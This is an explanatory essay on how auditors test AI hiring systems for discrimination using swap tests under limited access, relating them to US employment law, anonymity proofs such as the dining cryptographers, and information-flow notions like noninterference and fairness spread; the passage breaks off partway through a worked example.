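# Swap Tests for Discrimination by AI Systems When the Auditor Sees Only Outputs

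## What does a swap test ask, and what can the auditor see?

In a swap test, an auditor checks for discrimination by giving a decision-making system two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, or in a signal of it, and comparing the two decisions. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that a decision must not depend on under the law or an ethical rule. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications. The auditor submits an application under the name Emily Baker, and the system advances it to an interview. The auditor then submits the same application under the name Lakisha Baker, and the system rejects it. The two applications form a matched pair, and the different decisions give the auditor some evidence that the name affected the outcome.

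Social scientists first used this method to test human employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a famous experiment of this kind in 2004, and Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger one in 2022. In the AI version, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes it, an algorithm takes the employer's place, but the auditor still holds every job-relevant attribute fixed and varies one thing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used this design to test fourteen large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, with 24,024 paired job postings for each.

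It helps to write the decision as a formula:

d = f(g, u, h, r)

Here f is the system, d is its decision (say, "advance" or "reject"), g is the protected attribute, and u is the file that the auditor sees. The letter h stands for hidden inputs, which the system uses but the auditor neither sees nor sets, such as an applicant's account history. The letter r covers chance and routing. A language model generates its words partly at random, and the provider (the company that runs the audited system and controls what the auditor may see) may send one request to one version of the model and the next request to another. The same file can therefore get two different decisions when nothing about the applicant has changed.

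An application rarely states the applicant's race, so the auditor changes the name instead. The name is strictly part of u, but the auditor assumes that the system responds to it as a signal of g.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

People who ask whether a system discriminates may want to know whether its decision depends on g when everything else stays fixed, which US lawyers discuss under disparate treatment. Or they may want to know whether outcomes differ between groups in a pool of real applicants, which falls under disparate impact.

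A decision does not depend on g if, for any two values a and b of the attribute, every file u, and every set of hidden inputs h, f(a, u, h, r) and f(b, u, h, r) are equally likely to be "advance". Disparate impact compares the overall share of group a that advances with the overall share of group b, with u and h varying between the groups as they do in practice.

A lawsuit against Workday, a California company whose software screens applicants for other employers, involves both disparate treatment and disparate impact. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday replied that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The first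 statement concerns disparate treatment and the second, on its most natural reading, concerns disparate impact, and either could be true while the other was false. In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software weeds out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about the protected attribute.

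American courts use a kind of swap test for disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a US Supreme Court case about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A dismissal meets this test if the employer would have decided differently had the employee's sex been different, even if sex was not the main reason. The legal claim also requires intent, which a changed decision does not reveal, so a swap test supplies evidence for only part of the claim.

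The ruling is based on how an employer treats individuals. Gorsuch gave the example of an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. Both firings break the law, even though the employer may treat men and women about equally as groups.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a practice neutral on its face can still violate Title VII if it harms one group more than others and the employer cannot show a business need for it. Auditors usually look for disparate impact by dividing one group's selection rate by another's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines, a rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign.

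Either kind of discrimination can occur without the other. A system might ignore names and advance every applicant who has no gap in employment. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women have no gap, they advance at those rates, and the ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths. Yet both applications in a matched pair always get the same decision. Another system might advance only men for warehouse jobs and only women for office jobs. If half of each sex applies for each kind of job, men and women both advance at 50%, so their rates show no disparity. But the flip rate, the share of matched pairs on which the two decisions differ, is 100%.

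Real language models can behave a little like the warehouse system. In the hiring simulations of *Bias in the Tails* (2026), changing only the name on a résumé changed its score, but in no consistent direction, and the usual tests for disparate impact did not flag a disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes the related practical objection that group ratios can establish that a disparity exists, but a candidate who contests a rejection needs to know what produced that one decision.

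The legal standing of the two ideas has recently diverged in the United States. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, told its field offices to close their disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that people whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. A proposal to withdraw the guidelines has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

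Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the doctrine forces employers to show that a screening tool measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons no one can explain. The statute has not changed, and according to the National Law Review, Title VII still prohibits both kinds of discrimination whether or not the employer uses AI. A swap test therefore bears on the part of the law that neither side disputes.

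### Four levels of access

How far an auditor can get with either question depends on what the provider allows.

| Access | What the auditor has | Does the decision depend on g? | Do groups fare differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | A record of files and outcomes that the auditor did not choose | Only with further assumptions about how the decisions arose | Yes, for people in the record whose group is known |
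| Full queries | The power to submit any input, with nothing hidden | Yes, for the files submitted | Yes, if the files resemble those of real applicants |
| Partial queries | The power to submit files, while the system also uses hidden inputs | Only for the values of h in force during the test | Only if both u and h are realistic |
| Code or weights | The program itself, or the numbers that training has fixed inside the model | Yes, in principle for every input | Only with data on real applicants |

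The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 are an example of auditing from past decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must use historical data unless there is too little of it. An auditor can meet these requirements without submitting any matched pairs.

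Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit queries. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to also being able to inspect every component. They consider training data or a description of the training process weaker evidence, because the same data and procedure can produce many models that behave differently, while a query tests the specific model the company will release. They concede that queries cannot establish what the developers intended.

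But an outsider who tests a live product seldom has full queries. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical outside investigator, such as a regulator who arrives after an incident, as having only inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour. The company that deploys the model holds the logs, the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each request) and any documents the model consults. The prompt and the documents can change a decision, and both belong to h. A regulator who submits matched pairs through the ordinary application form is therefore probably working with partial queries, perhaps without knowing it.

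Much of the literature instead sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Authors use these words differently, so an auditor who is promised grey-box access can't tell from the term alone what they will see. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a grey-box auditor sees only a score and a decision, and "white-box" can mean seeing the raw number behind the score but not the model's parameters. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reserves "white-box" for access to the weights and intermediate computations, and adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation and internal test results.

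Deeper access to a system does not always improve an auditor's estimate of disparities between groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They then trained auditing programs to estimate how far each classifier was from demographic parity, meaning that each group receives each decision at the same rate. The number of queries and the size of the auditing program mattered more than access to the classifier's inner layers. The classifiers had only five input features, and the study measured gaps between group averages rather than flip rates, so the finding does not settle how much access a swap test needs.

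### Views and distances

An observer's view is everything they can see of a system's behaviour. Different observers can have different views of the same system. A rejected applicant sees a single decision, while the employer may see every decision and the file that led to it. The form of the output also matters. Suppose the screening system advances any application with a score above 0.5, and gives Emily Baker 0.9 and Lakisha Baker 0.6. Both applications advance, so an auditor who sees only decisions would miss the large difference in scores.

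Two cases are indistinguishable to an observer if they produce the same probabilities over everything in that observer's view, so that no test on the view can tell them apart. The definition uses probabilities because r can change the outcome from run to run. A borderline file might advance on one run and fail on the next by chance, so a single pair of results doesn't show whether one name has better odds than the other.

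When the odds do differ, total variation distance measures by how much. Write down the probability of each outcome under each name, take the absolute differences, add them up and halve the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P and Q are the two lists of probabilities, and a runs over the possible outcomes. Say the system advances a file 60% of the time under one name and 40% of the time under the other. The probabilities of "advance" differ by 0.2, and so do the probabilities of "reject", which are 40% and 60%. The differences add up to 0.4, and half of that gives a distance of 0.2.

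D ranges from 0, when the two cases are indistinguishable, to 1, when a single observation always tells them apart. Values in between measure how well an observer who sees only one decision can guess which name was on the file. If a fair coin toss determines the name, the observer's best strategy is to guess the favoured name after "advance" and the other name after "reject". This strategy is right 60% of the time here, compared with 50% for blind guessing. In general, the best guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2.

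*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines fairness using distances of this kind. Someone, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, first sets a distance between any two people based on how alike they are for the task. The distance between the two people's outcome probabilities must then be no greater than the distance between the people. A swap test is the strictest case, because the two applicants are identical for the purposes of the job and so the permitted distance between their outcome probabilities is 0.

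Any such distance depends on what the observer sees. The system that advances only men for warehouse jobs and only women for office jobs advances 50% of men and 50% of women, so an observer who sees only decisions finds a distance of 0. If the observer also sees the type of job, the possible entries for men are "warehouse, advance" and "office, reject", at 50% each, and for women they are "warehouse, reject" and "office, advance", also at 50% each. The lists have no entry in common, so the distance is 1. Removing detail can never increase the distance. Dwork and colleagues point out that further processing of the outcomes, even random processing, preserves their guarantee. It does so because processing can never increase the distance between two lists of probabilities.

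Researchers on anonymous communication use indistinguishability in their proofs, treating two users as anonymous if they can exchange behaviour without changing what the observer sees. Applying the same reasoning to two values of a protected attribute does not prove equal treatment, because a swap can go unnoticed simply because the observer sees too little. Whether the decision depends on the attribute is a fact about f, across every u and h, and is close to what computer security researchers call noninterference. An observer who saw only the decisions of the warehouse-and-office system would notice nothing if men and women changed places, although sex determined the outcome of every application.

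## How does the anonymity proof by exchanging two users work?

To prove that a system keeps its users anonymous, an exchange proof maps the system onto itself so that two users trade roles while everything the observer sees stays the same. Computer scientists had long used this argument for systems without probabilities. *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (Garcia, van Rossum and Sokolova, 2007) extended it to systems in which some events happen by chance and others depend on choices that the design leaves open. The paper's main example is the dining cryptographers, a puzzle that David Chaum published in 1988.

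### The dining cryptographers

Three cryptographers, Alice, Bob and Carol, are having dinner when the waiter tells them that someone has already paid the bill. The payer is either one of the three or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, they respect that person's wish to stay anonymous.

Each pair flips a coin that the third person cannot see. Each person therefore sees two coins and announces whether the coins match (two heads or two tails) or differ. Anyone who paid announces the opposite of what they see.

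To see what the announcements reveal, write 0 for heads and for "agree", and 1 for tails and for "disagree". Let AB be the coin that Alice and Bob share, and so on. Let p be 1 for a person who paid and 0 for a person who did not. The announcements are then:

Alice: AB + AC + p(Alice)

Bob: AB + BC + p(Bob)

Carol: AC + BC + p(Carol)

Here 1 + 1 counts as 0. In the sum of all three announcements, every coin appears twice and cancels out, which leaves only the p's. So an odd number of "disagree" announcements means one of the diners paid, and an even number means the NSA did.

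The announcements do not reveal which diner paid. The table lists the announcements in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, with "a" for "agree" and "d" for "disagree".

| Coins | NSA paid | Alice paid | Bob paid | Carol paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | a a a | d a a | a d a | a a d |
| AB differs from the other two | d d a | a d a | d a a | d d d |
| AC differs from the other two | d a d | a a d | d d d | d a a |
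| BC differs from the other two | a d d | d d d | a a d | a d a |

Each row covers two of the eight equally likely results of the coin flips, so each row has a probability of 1/4. If a diner paid, the possible sets of announcements are "d a a", "a d a", "a a d" and "d d d". Each of them appears exactly once in Alice's column, once in Bob's and once in Carol's. Each therefore has a probability of 1/4 whoever paid. (Garcia and colleagues print 1/4 for all eight conceivable sets, but the four with an even number of "disagree" cannot occur when a diner has paid.)

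Exchanging two users gives the same result without a table. For any evening on which Alice paid, we can construct another on which Bob paid instead and the coin that Alice and Bob share landed the other way. Alice's announcement flips once because she now tells the truth and again because one of her coins has turned, so it stays the same. Bob's also flips twice, and nothing changes for Carol, so all three announcements are the same on both evenings. If the coin is fair, the two evenings are equally likely. Even Carol can't tell them apart, because she never sees the coin that turned.

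The argument fails if the coins are unfair. *Probabilistic Anonymity via Coalgebraic Simulations* (Hasuo, Kawabe and Sakurada, 2010) analyzes the case where each coin lands heads nine times in ten. All three coins then match with probability 0.73, and each of the other rows in the table has probability 0.09. "Disagree, agree, agree" therefore has probability 0.73 if Alice paid and 0.09 if Bob paid. The total variation distance between the two cases is 0.64, so an observer who thought Alice and Bob equally likely to have paid could guess correctly 82% of the time.

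Yet even with these unfair coins, every set of announcements remains possible no matter who paid. Some earlier definitions of anonymity required only this. *A Formalization of Anonymity and Onion Routing*, by Mauw, Verschuren and de Vink, defines a user as anonymous within a group if everything the system might do for that user looks the same to the observer as something it might do for each other member. Steve Schneider and Abraham Sidiropoulos had proposed a similar definition in 1996. The dining cryptographers with unfair coins would satisfy both definitions.

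### Anonymity as independence

A definition for systems that involve chance has to compare probabilities. Let o be anything the observer might see, and let i and j be two users. The system is anonymous if, for every such o, i and j:

P(o | i acted) = P(o | j acted)

In other words, the two cases are indistinguishable to the observer. Garcia and colleagues start from a different formula and prove that it amounts to the same thing. They require that, once we know that some user acted, the user's identity and the observation are independent:

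P(o and i | someone acted) = P(o | someone acted) × P(i | someone acted)

The condition "someone acted" allows the system to reveal that one of the users did it. The dining cryptographers need this because they are trying to find out whether one of them paid.

Independence can hold even when observers suspect some users more than others. In an example from Hasuo and colleagues, one of two people donates either $5 or $10,000. Call them Alice and Bob, and suppose everyone knows that Bob is the donor two times out of three. If each, when donating, gives $5 nine times in ten, the arrangement is anonymous, because an observer who learns the amount still puts the probability of Bob at two thirds. But if Alice instead gives $10,000 nine times in ten and Bob's pattern is unchanged, a donation of $10,000 raises the probability that she is the donor from 33% to 82%.

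Joseph Halpern and Kevin O'Neill defined anonymity directly in terms of these beliefs. Their definition requires that an observation not change the probability that a particular user acted, given that someone did. Mohit Bhargava and Catuscia Palamidessi later showed that, under reasonable assumptions, this agrees with comparing P(o | i acted) and P(o | j acted).

### Why the proof collapses if the scheduler sees everything

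The table leaves out the order in which the diners speak. Chaum's rules do not specify that order, but an observer in the room would hear it.

Garcia and colleagues model the dinner as seven components running in parallel: the three diners, the three coins, and a master that decides who pays. The coins have fixed probabilities, but the model leaves other choices open, such as which component moves next. A scheduler is a rule that makes these choices based on the history so far, perhaps at random. Once the scheduler is fixed, every event in the model has a definite probability.

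Researchers usually require a property to hold under every possible scheduler, which is too strict for anonymity. The requirement suits a claim such as "the system finishes with a probability of at least 0.9", which should be true however the open choices turn out. But one possible scheduler chooses the speaking order based on who paid, so that the payer speaks last. The announcements still have a probability of 1/4 each, but anyone who hears the order knows for certain who paid. Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol therefore fails the requirement, even though it is the standard example of an anonymous protocol.

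The trouble is that this scheduler uses information that nobody in a position to influence the order would have. An attacker on a computer network might delay some messages and so affect who speaks last. To put the payer last, however, the attacker would already have to know who paid. (In a deployed AI system, routing and chance settle the open choices, and nothing guarantees that they depend only on what an auditor can see.)

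Bhargava and Palamidessi had dealt with this in 2005 by fixing the speaking order in advance. But their definition also compared users across different schedulers, which caused another problem. Suppose the scheduler may choose between two vocabularies, so that the diners say either "agree" and "disagree" or "equal" and "unequal". The sequence "agree, disagree, agree" has a probability of 1/4 if Alice paid and the scheduler chose the first vocabulary, but 0 if Bob paid and the scheduler chose the second. Under their definition, this difference is a leak, even though the choice of words did not depend on who paid. Garcia and colleagues avoid this by comparing users only under the same scheduler.

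### Admissible schedulers

Their remedy for the payer who speaks last is to restrict what the scheduler can use. An admissible scheduler is one whose choices may depend only on what the adversary can observe. Definition 6.1 in the paper expresses this as a condition on any two histories π₁ and π₂:

if trace(π₁) = trace(π₂) and last(π₁) ~ last(π₂), then ξ(π₁) ≡ ξ(π₂)

The trace of a history is the list of actions in it, "last" is the state the history has reached, and ξ is the scheduler. The sign ~ means that the two states are equivalent. The system can do the same things from either one, with the same probabilities, and this remains true at every later step. The sign ≡ means that the scheduler's choices are the same up to this equivalence.

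Each evening on which Alice paid is paired with one on which Bob paid. At every moment, the diners have said the same things on both evenings, and the same things can happen next. The scheduler must therefore make the same choice on both. If Alice speaks last on one evening, she also speaks last on the other, so her place in the order no longer reveals whether she paid.

However, the definition works only if the modeller has already hidden the secret actions by replacing them all with the same blank action. A trace contains every action in a history, including those the adversary cannot observe. If the model records "Alice is to pay" and "Bob is to pay" as two different actions, then histories with different payers have different traces, so the condition never applies to them and the scheduler can again put the payer last. Garcia and colleagues do hide the payment instructions and the results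 of the coin flips in their model of the dinner, but Definition 6.1 does not require it.

After restricting the scheduler, they define a system as anonymous if identity and observation are independent under every admissible scheduler. They also prove that every system of this kind has at least one admissible scheduler. This matters because a system with none would automatically count as anonymous.

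### The automorphism theorem

Theorem 7.2 in the paper generalizes the exchange by showing that a system is anonymous if for every two users there is an automorphism that turns the histories in which one of them acted into those in which the other did. An automorphism matches the system's states one-to-one with each other so that if the system can move from state s to state t with a certain probability and visible action, it can also move from the partner of s to the partner of t with the same probability and visible action. All actions that the adversary cannot observe count as one blank action.

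For Alice and Bob, the automorphism pairs each state in which Alice pays with one in which Bob pays and coin AB shows its other side. Each diner's private knowledge changes accordingly. The automorphism maps each state in which Carol or the NSA pays to itself.

The proof relies on the payment coming before the coin flips. If the coins could land first, the automorphism would have to turn over coin AB before anyone had paid, which would also change the announcements when Carol or the NSA turned out to be the payer.

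The 2007 version of the paper states the theorem without a proof. Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, a doctoral thesis, proves a revised form of it. Applied to the dinner, the proof goes like this:

1. Take any history in which the master chooses Alice and the observer sees o. The automorphism turns it into a history in which the master chooses Bob and the observer still sees o. Because the automorphism also works in reverse, this pairs off all the histories of both kinds, with none left over.
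2. Wherever the model leaves a choice open, the scheduler has the same information in both histories of a pair. An admissible scheduler must therefore choose the same next step in both.
3. Wherever chance decides, the two corresponding steps have the same probability, because the automorphism preserves probabilities.
4. It follows that everything before the master's choice is equally likely in both histories, and so is everything after it. Only the probability of the choice itself could differ.
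5. To find P(o | Alice paid), add up the probabilities of all the histories in which Alice paid and the observer saw o, and divide by the total probability that Alice paid. The probability that the master chooses Alice is a factor in both numbers and cancels out. The same happens for Bob, and what remains is equal.

Written as a formula, with q for the probability that the master chooses Alice, step 5 is:

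P(o | Alice paid) = Σ P(before) × q × P(after) / Σ P(before) × q

The sum on top runs over the histories in which the observer sees o.

Because q cancels, how often each diner pays does not matter. Andrés shows that a system that is anonymous for one set of prior probabilities is anonymous for all of them. If the exchange proves anonymity for diners who are equally likely to pay, the result therefore also holds for a group in which Alice nearly always pays.

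Constructing the automorphism requires a full model of the system, including every state, every possible move and every probability, even those of coins that the observer never sees. A record of the announcements would not be enough, however long it was. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are equally likely to pay, and imagine a faulty protocol with no coins. Three times out of four, the payer says "disagree" and the others say "agree". The rest of the time, all three say "disagree". Over many dinners, each of the four possible sets of announcements would come up a quarter of the time, as in Chaum's protocol, even though the faulty protocol reveals the payer whenever only one person says "disagree".

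### What Andrés changed

Andrés, whose supervisors included van Rossum and Palamidessi, also redefined admissible schedulers. The scheduler in the 2007 model decides many things, including who pays, while the one in the thesis decides only which component moves next or which two components communicate. Everything else is random, with fixed probabilities.

The thesis compares the scheduler to someone sitting in front of a screen with a button for each available move. After each press, the screen shows any visible output and a new set of buttons. The scheduler's information consists of the buttons it has had, the ones it has pressed and the outputs, with a blank in place of every secret action. If t(σ) is this record for a history σ, and ζ is the scheduler, then ζ is admissible if:

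t(σ) = t(σ′) implies ζ(σ) = ζ(σ′)

The definition now hides the secrets, so a modeller cannot forget to hide them. It also no longer depends on whether two states are equivalent. Andrés explains that in more general systems, different secrets may lead to different sets of available moves, and it is unclear whether a realistic scheduler should be able to detect this. In the simpler model, the record includes the available moves, so two histories with the same record always have the same moves available.

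Andrés then considers three observers. An outsider sees only the visible actions. An insider also sees which component makes each move, and an observer who colludes with the scheduler also sees which components could have moved. Some systems are anonymous to the outsider but not to the insider. For example, if a secret determines which of two machines prints a receipt, and the receipts are identical, the insider can learn the secret by seeing which machine printed the receipt, but the outsider can't. Andrés proves that any system that is anonymous to the insider is also anonymous to the colluding observer.

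The revised theorem applies to a narrower range of systems. Only one component may make a secret choice, and it may make only one. The dining cryptographers and many voting systems meet this condition. A component also may not run two of its own activities in parallel. If the machine that the secret selects can do a and b in either order, the scheduler can choose the order based on which machine is active. An outsider who sees only the order would then learn the secret.

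Anonymity also doesn't require an automorphism. In one of the thesis's examples, the observer sees either a or b after a secret choice between two options. If we fill in numbers, a hidden fair coin might decide whether a has a probability of 90% or 10% after option 1, and 60% or 40% after option 2. The overall probability of a is 50% for both options, so the observer learns nothing about the secret. But no automorphism exchanges the options, because the state in which a has a probability of 90% has no matching state after option 2. An auditor who fails to find an exchange has therefore not shown that the system leaks.

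A procedure that settles every case may not exist. Andrés notes that several related problems with restricted schedulers are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

Later work returned to components with activities of their own. Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, divides the scheduler into a global one, which chooses between components, and local ones, which make the choices inside them. In this research, Alvim, Andrés, Palamidessi and van Rossum use restrictions on both kinds of scheduler to define when two processes are equivalent for security purposes. According to Andrés, the research does not provide a method for verifying that a system is anonymous.

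Hasuo and colleagues prove anonymity by comparing a system with a second one that is anonymous by design, rather than by exchanging pairs of users. They adapt a method that Yoshinobu Kawabe, Hideki Sakurada and others had developed for systems without probabilities. They build the second system from the original. Wherever a user acts in the original, the second system assigns the action at random to one of the users, in proportion to how likely each was to act in the first place. They then have to show that the original can imitate the second system step by step, which mathematicians call a simulation. If it can, both systems produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so the original is anonymous too. Their method applies only to systems in which chance decides everything, so the question of what a scheduler may know does not arise.

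### Swapping votes

Researchers on electronic voting use an exchange to define privacy as well as to prove it. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2009), in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols*, study privacy in terms of what an attacker can tell apart. Blanchet and Smyth (2016), in *Automated Reasoning for Equivalences in the Applied Pi Calculus with Barriers*, write the condition as:

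V(A, v) | V(B, v′) ≈ V(A, v′) | V(B, v)

V(A, v) stands for voter A casting vote v, and the vertical bar means that the two voters act in parallel. The sign ≈ means that no attacker can tell the left side from the right. The condition therefore holds if A and B can swap votes without an attacker noticing. Unlike the definitions for the dining cryptographers, this one concerns only what can happen, not how likely it is.

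A voting system can reveal who voted and how many votes each side received. It must hide only the link between a voter and a vote, and swapping two voters' votes changes nothing except that link. Delaune and Kremer point out in *Formalising security properties in electronic voting protocols* that changing only one person's vote would change the published result, so every election would fail the test. Replacing one voter with another wouldn't work either, because officials have to know who is voting to check that they are eligible.

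The result of an election that passes the test can still reveal a lot about how people voted. Suppose three people vote, and an observer thinks each of them is as likely to vote yes as no. If the result is one yes and two noes, the probability that any particular voter voted yes falls from 50% to 33%. If all three vote yes, the observer knows how everyone voted. Garcia and colleagues accept this and require only that watching the election add nothing to what the result already reveals. The definition also requires at least two honest voters, because if there were only one, the others could work out that person's vote by subtracting their own votes from the total.

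The order of events can reveal how people voted, much as it revealed the payer. In an example from Blanchet and Smyth, each voter sends their name and then their vote over an anonymous channel. If the messages arrive as "A, yes, B, no", an observer can infer who cast which vote, because the messages could not have arrived in this order if A had voted no and B yes. One solution is a barrier, a point where each voter must wait until all the others have reached it. If all the names arrive before the barrier and all the votes after it, the order no longer links names to votes.

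Barriers also help with automated proofs. ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols, compares two versions of a system by matching each process with its counterpart. It therefore matches A voting yes with A voting no, and the proof fails even if the swap would go unnoticed. Blanchet and Smyth prove that the program may exchange the data of two processes at a barrier. After the barrier, it can match A's yes vote with B's yes vote, and the proof succeeds.

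Swapping two votes works as a test only if the result stays the same. At a shareholders' meeting, votes may carry different weights. If A holds 60 shares, B holds 40, and they vote on opposite sides, swapping their votes reverses the outcome. Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech conclude in *Defining Privacy for Weighted Votes, Single and Multi-Voter Coercion* that definitions based on swapping are unsuitable for such elections, because anyone can tell the two cases apart from the result alone.

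## What does an exchange proof say about fairness?

In its original setting, an exchange proof shows that an observer cannot tell which of two users acted. An audit for discrimination deals with groups of applicants instead of users, and with decisions instead of observations. The other parts of the definition translate as follows:

| Anonymity | Hiring |
|---|---|
| Users i and j | Values a and b of the protected attribute |
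| Someone acted | Someone applied |
| The observation o | The decision d |
| The observer cannot tell who acted | The decision reveals nothing about the applicant's group |
| The scheduler | Whatever settles the routing and timing of requests |

The anonymity condition that Garcia and colleagues use, P(o | i acted) = P(o | j acted), then becomes:

P(d | a) = P(d | b)

If d is "advance", this means the same share of each group advances, which is demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues point out that under parity, a person's outcome gives no information about which group they belong to. An anonymity researcher would recognize this as the independence of identity and observation.

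The formula doesn't mention the applicant's file. This omission didn't matter for the dining cryptographers, who differed only in whether they had paid. Applicants differ in their qualifications as well as in the attribute being tested, so an auditor has to decide what, if anything, should change in the file when that attribute changes.

### Changing the attribute or exchanging the people

One option is to keep the file fixed. Computer security researchers do something similar when they check whether a program leaks a secret, such as a password. They change the secret, keep every other input the same, and ask whether the output can change. If it never does, the program satisfies noninterference. Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow* (2022), proposed treating a protected attribute as the secret. Suppose for now that the system has no hidden inputs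 and makes no random choices, so that its decision is f(g, u). Noninterference then requires, for every file u and any two values a and b of the attribute:

f(a, u) = f(b, u)

A swap test checks this equation for one file at a time.

Exchanging two whole people is different, because their qualifications move with them. Suppose Emily Baker has ten years of experience and Lakisha Baker has two, and the system advances anyone with at least five. If Lakisha takes Emily's place and brings her own file, the decision changes from "advance" to "reject", even though the system ignores race. An exchange can also hide discrimination. Suppose Emily has two years of experience and Lakisha has ten, and the system requires one year from white applicants and eight from Black applicants. Both women advance, so exchanging them doesn't change the decision.

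Exchanging only the files, as researchers on electronic voting exchange two votes, doesn't help an auditor detect discrimination. Suppose a system advances every white applicant and rejects every Black applicant. Emily, who is white, advances with either file, and Lakisha, who is Black, is rejected with either file, so an observer would not notice the exchange. *An Epistemic Approach to Compositional Reasoning about Anonymity and Privacy* (2013) uses the term role interchangeability for cases where, as far as an observer can tell, two people could have traded actions. This property hides which vote or file belongs to which person, but an auditor needs to know how a person's group is linked to the decision.

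### When noninterference implies demographic parity

Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that noninterference implies demographic parity if the attribute and the file are independent. Independence means that every file is equally common in every group. The proof has three steps:

1. The share of group a that receives decision d is the sum of P(u | a) over all files u for which f(a, u) = d.
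2. Because the file is independent of the group, P(u | a) and P(u | b) both equal P(u).
3. Because of noninterference, f(a, u) = d for exactly the same files as f(b, u) = d. The sum for group b therefore has the same terms as the sum for group a.

As a formula:

P(d | a) = Σ P(u) [over u with f(a, u) = d] = Σ P(u) [over u with f(b, u) = d] = P(d | b)

Real applicants rarely satisfy the independence condition. The system that rejects everyone with an employment gap satisfies noninterference but not parity, because gaps are more common among the women. Teuber and Beckert call independence "a strong – if not too strong – assumption" for fairness analyses, and they later replace it with a causal model of how the attribute affects the file.

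They also assume that the system makes no random choices. A program that does fits the definition if we count its random numbers as part of u, but noninterference then requires more than equal probabilities. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin for each application and advances group A on heads and group B on tails. Every applicant has a 50% chance of advancing, but with the coin held fixed, changing the group always changes the decision. An auditor who can't control the coin can't distinguish this system from one that advances everyone on heads. When a system makes random choices, testing its outputs can therefore support a claim of equal probabilities but not one of noninterference in this strict sense.

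### Parity without noninterference

Demographic parity does not imply noninterference, even when the attribute and the file are independent. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 in both group A and group B. The system advances members of group A who score 6 or more and members of group B who score 5 or less. Half of each group advances, so parity holds. But an applicant from group A with a score of 8 advances, while an otherwise identical applicant from group B does not. Changing only the group changes the decision at every score, so the flip rate is 100%.

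The exchange proof nevertheless works for this system if the observer sees only decisions. We can pair each member of group A who scored s with a member of group B who scored 11 − s, so a 10 is paired with a 1, a 9 with a 2, and so on. The two people in each pair receive the same decision, and their scores are equally likely, so the observer notices no change when the groups trade places. The proof therefore establishes demographic parity but not noninterference. Andrés presents automorphisms as a way to prove both anonymity and a probabilistic form of noninterference. To prove noninterference this way in hiring, we would have to pair each applicant with someone who has the same file, and no such pairing preserves the decisions here.

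In *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools*, Teuber and Beckert give a similar example about loans of 1 to 10 units. The lender approves applicants of one gender if they ask for at most T units, and applicants of the other gender if they ask for more than 10 − T. If T is 5, one gender gets only small loans and the other only large ones.

If every amount is equally common, parity holds for every whole number T from 0 to 10, because the lender approves T of the ten possible amounts for each gender. But the share of amounts for which gender decides the outcome changes with T. It rises from zero when T is 0 to 60% when T is 3 and 100% when T is 5, then falls back to zero when T is 10 and the lender approves everyone. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would find parity in all eleven versions of the program.

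### Fairness spread

Noninterference is all or nothing, so a system that violates it for one file in a million fails just as one that violates it for every file does. Teuber and Beckert therefore define a measure called fairness spread for systems with two possible decisions:

S = Σ P(u) × max [P(advance | a, u) − P(advance | b, u)]

For each file u, we find the groups with the best and worst chances of advancing and take the difference. The spread is the average of these differences over all files, with more weight given to common files. With only two possible decisions, the difference for each file is the total variation distance between those two groups' outcomes. A spread of 0 means group makes no difference to anyone's chances, and a spread of 1 means that for every file, some group always advances and another never does.

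They calculate the spread for three small loan programs. The applicants belong to ten groups, numbered 0 to 9, which could be age brackets. Credit scores run from 1 to 10, and each score is equally common.

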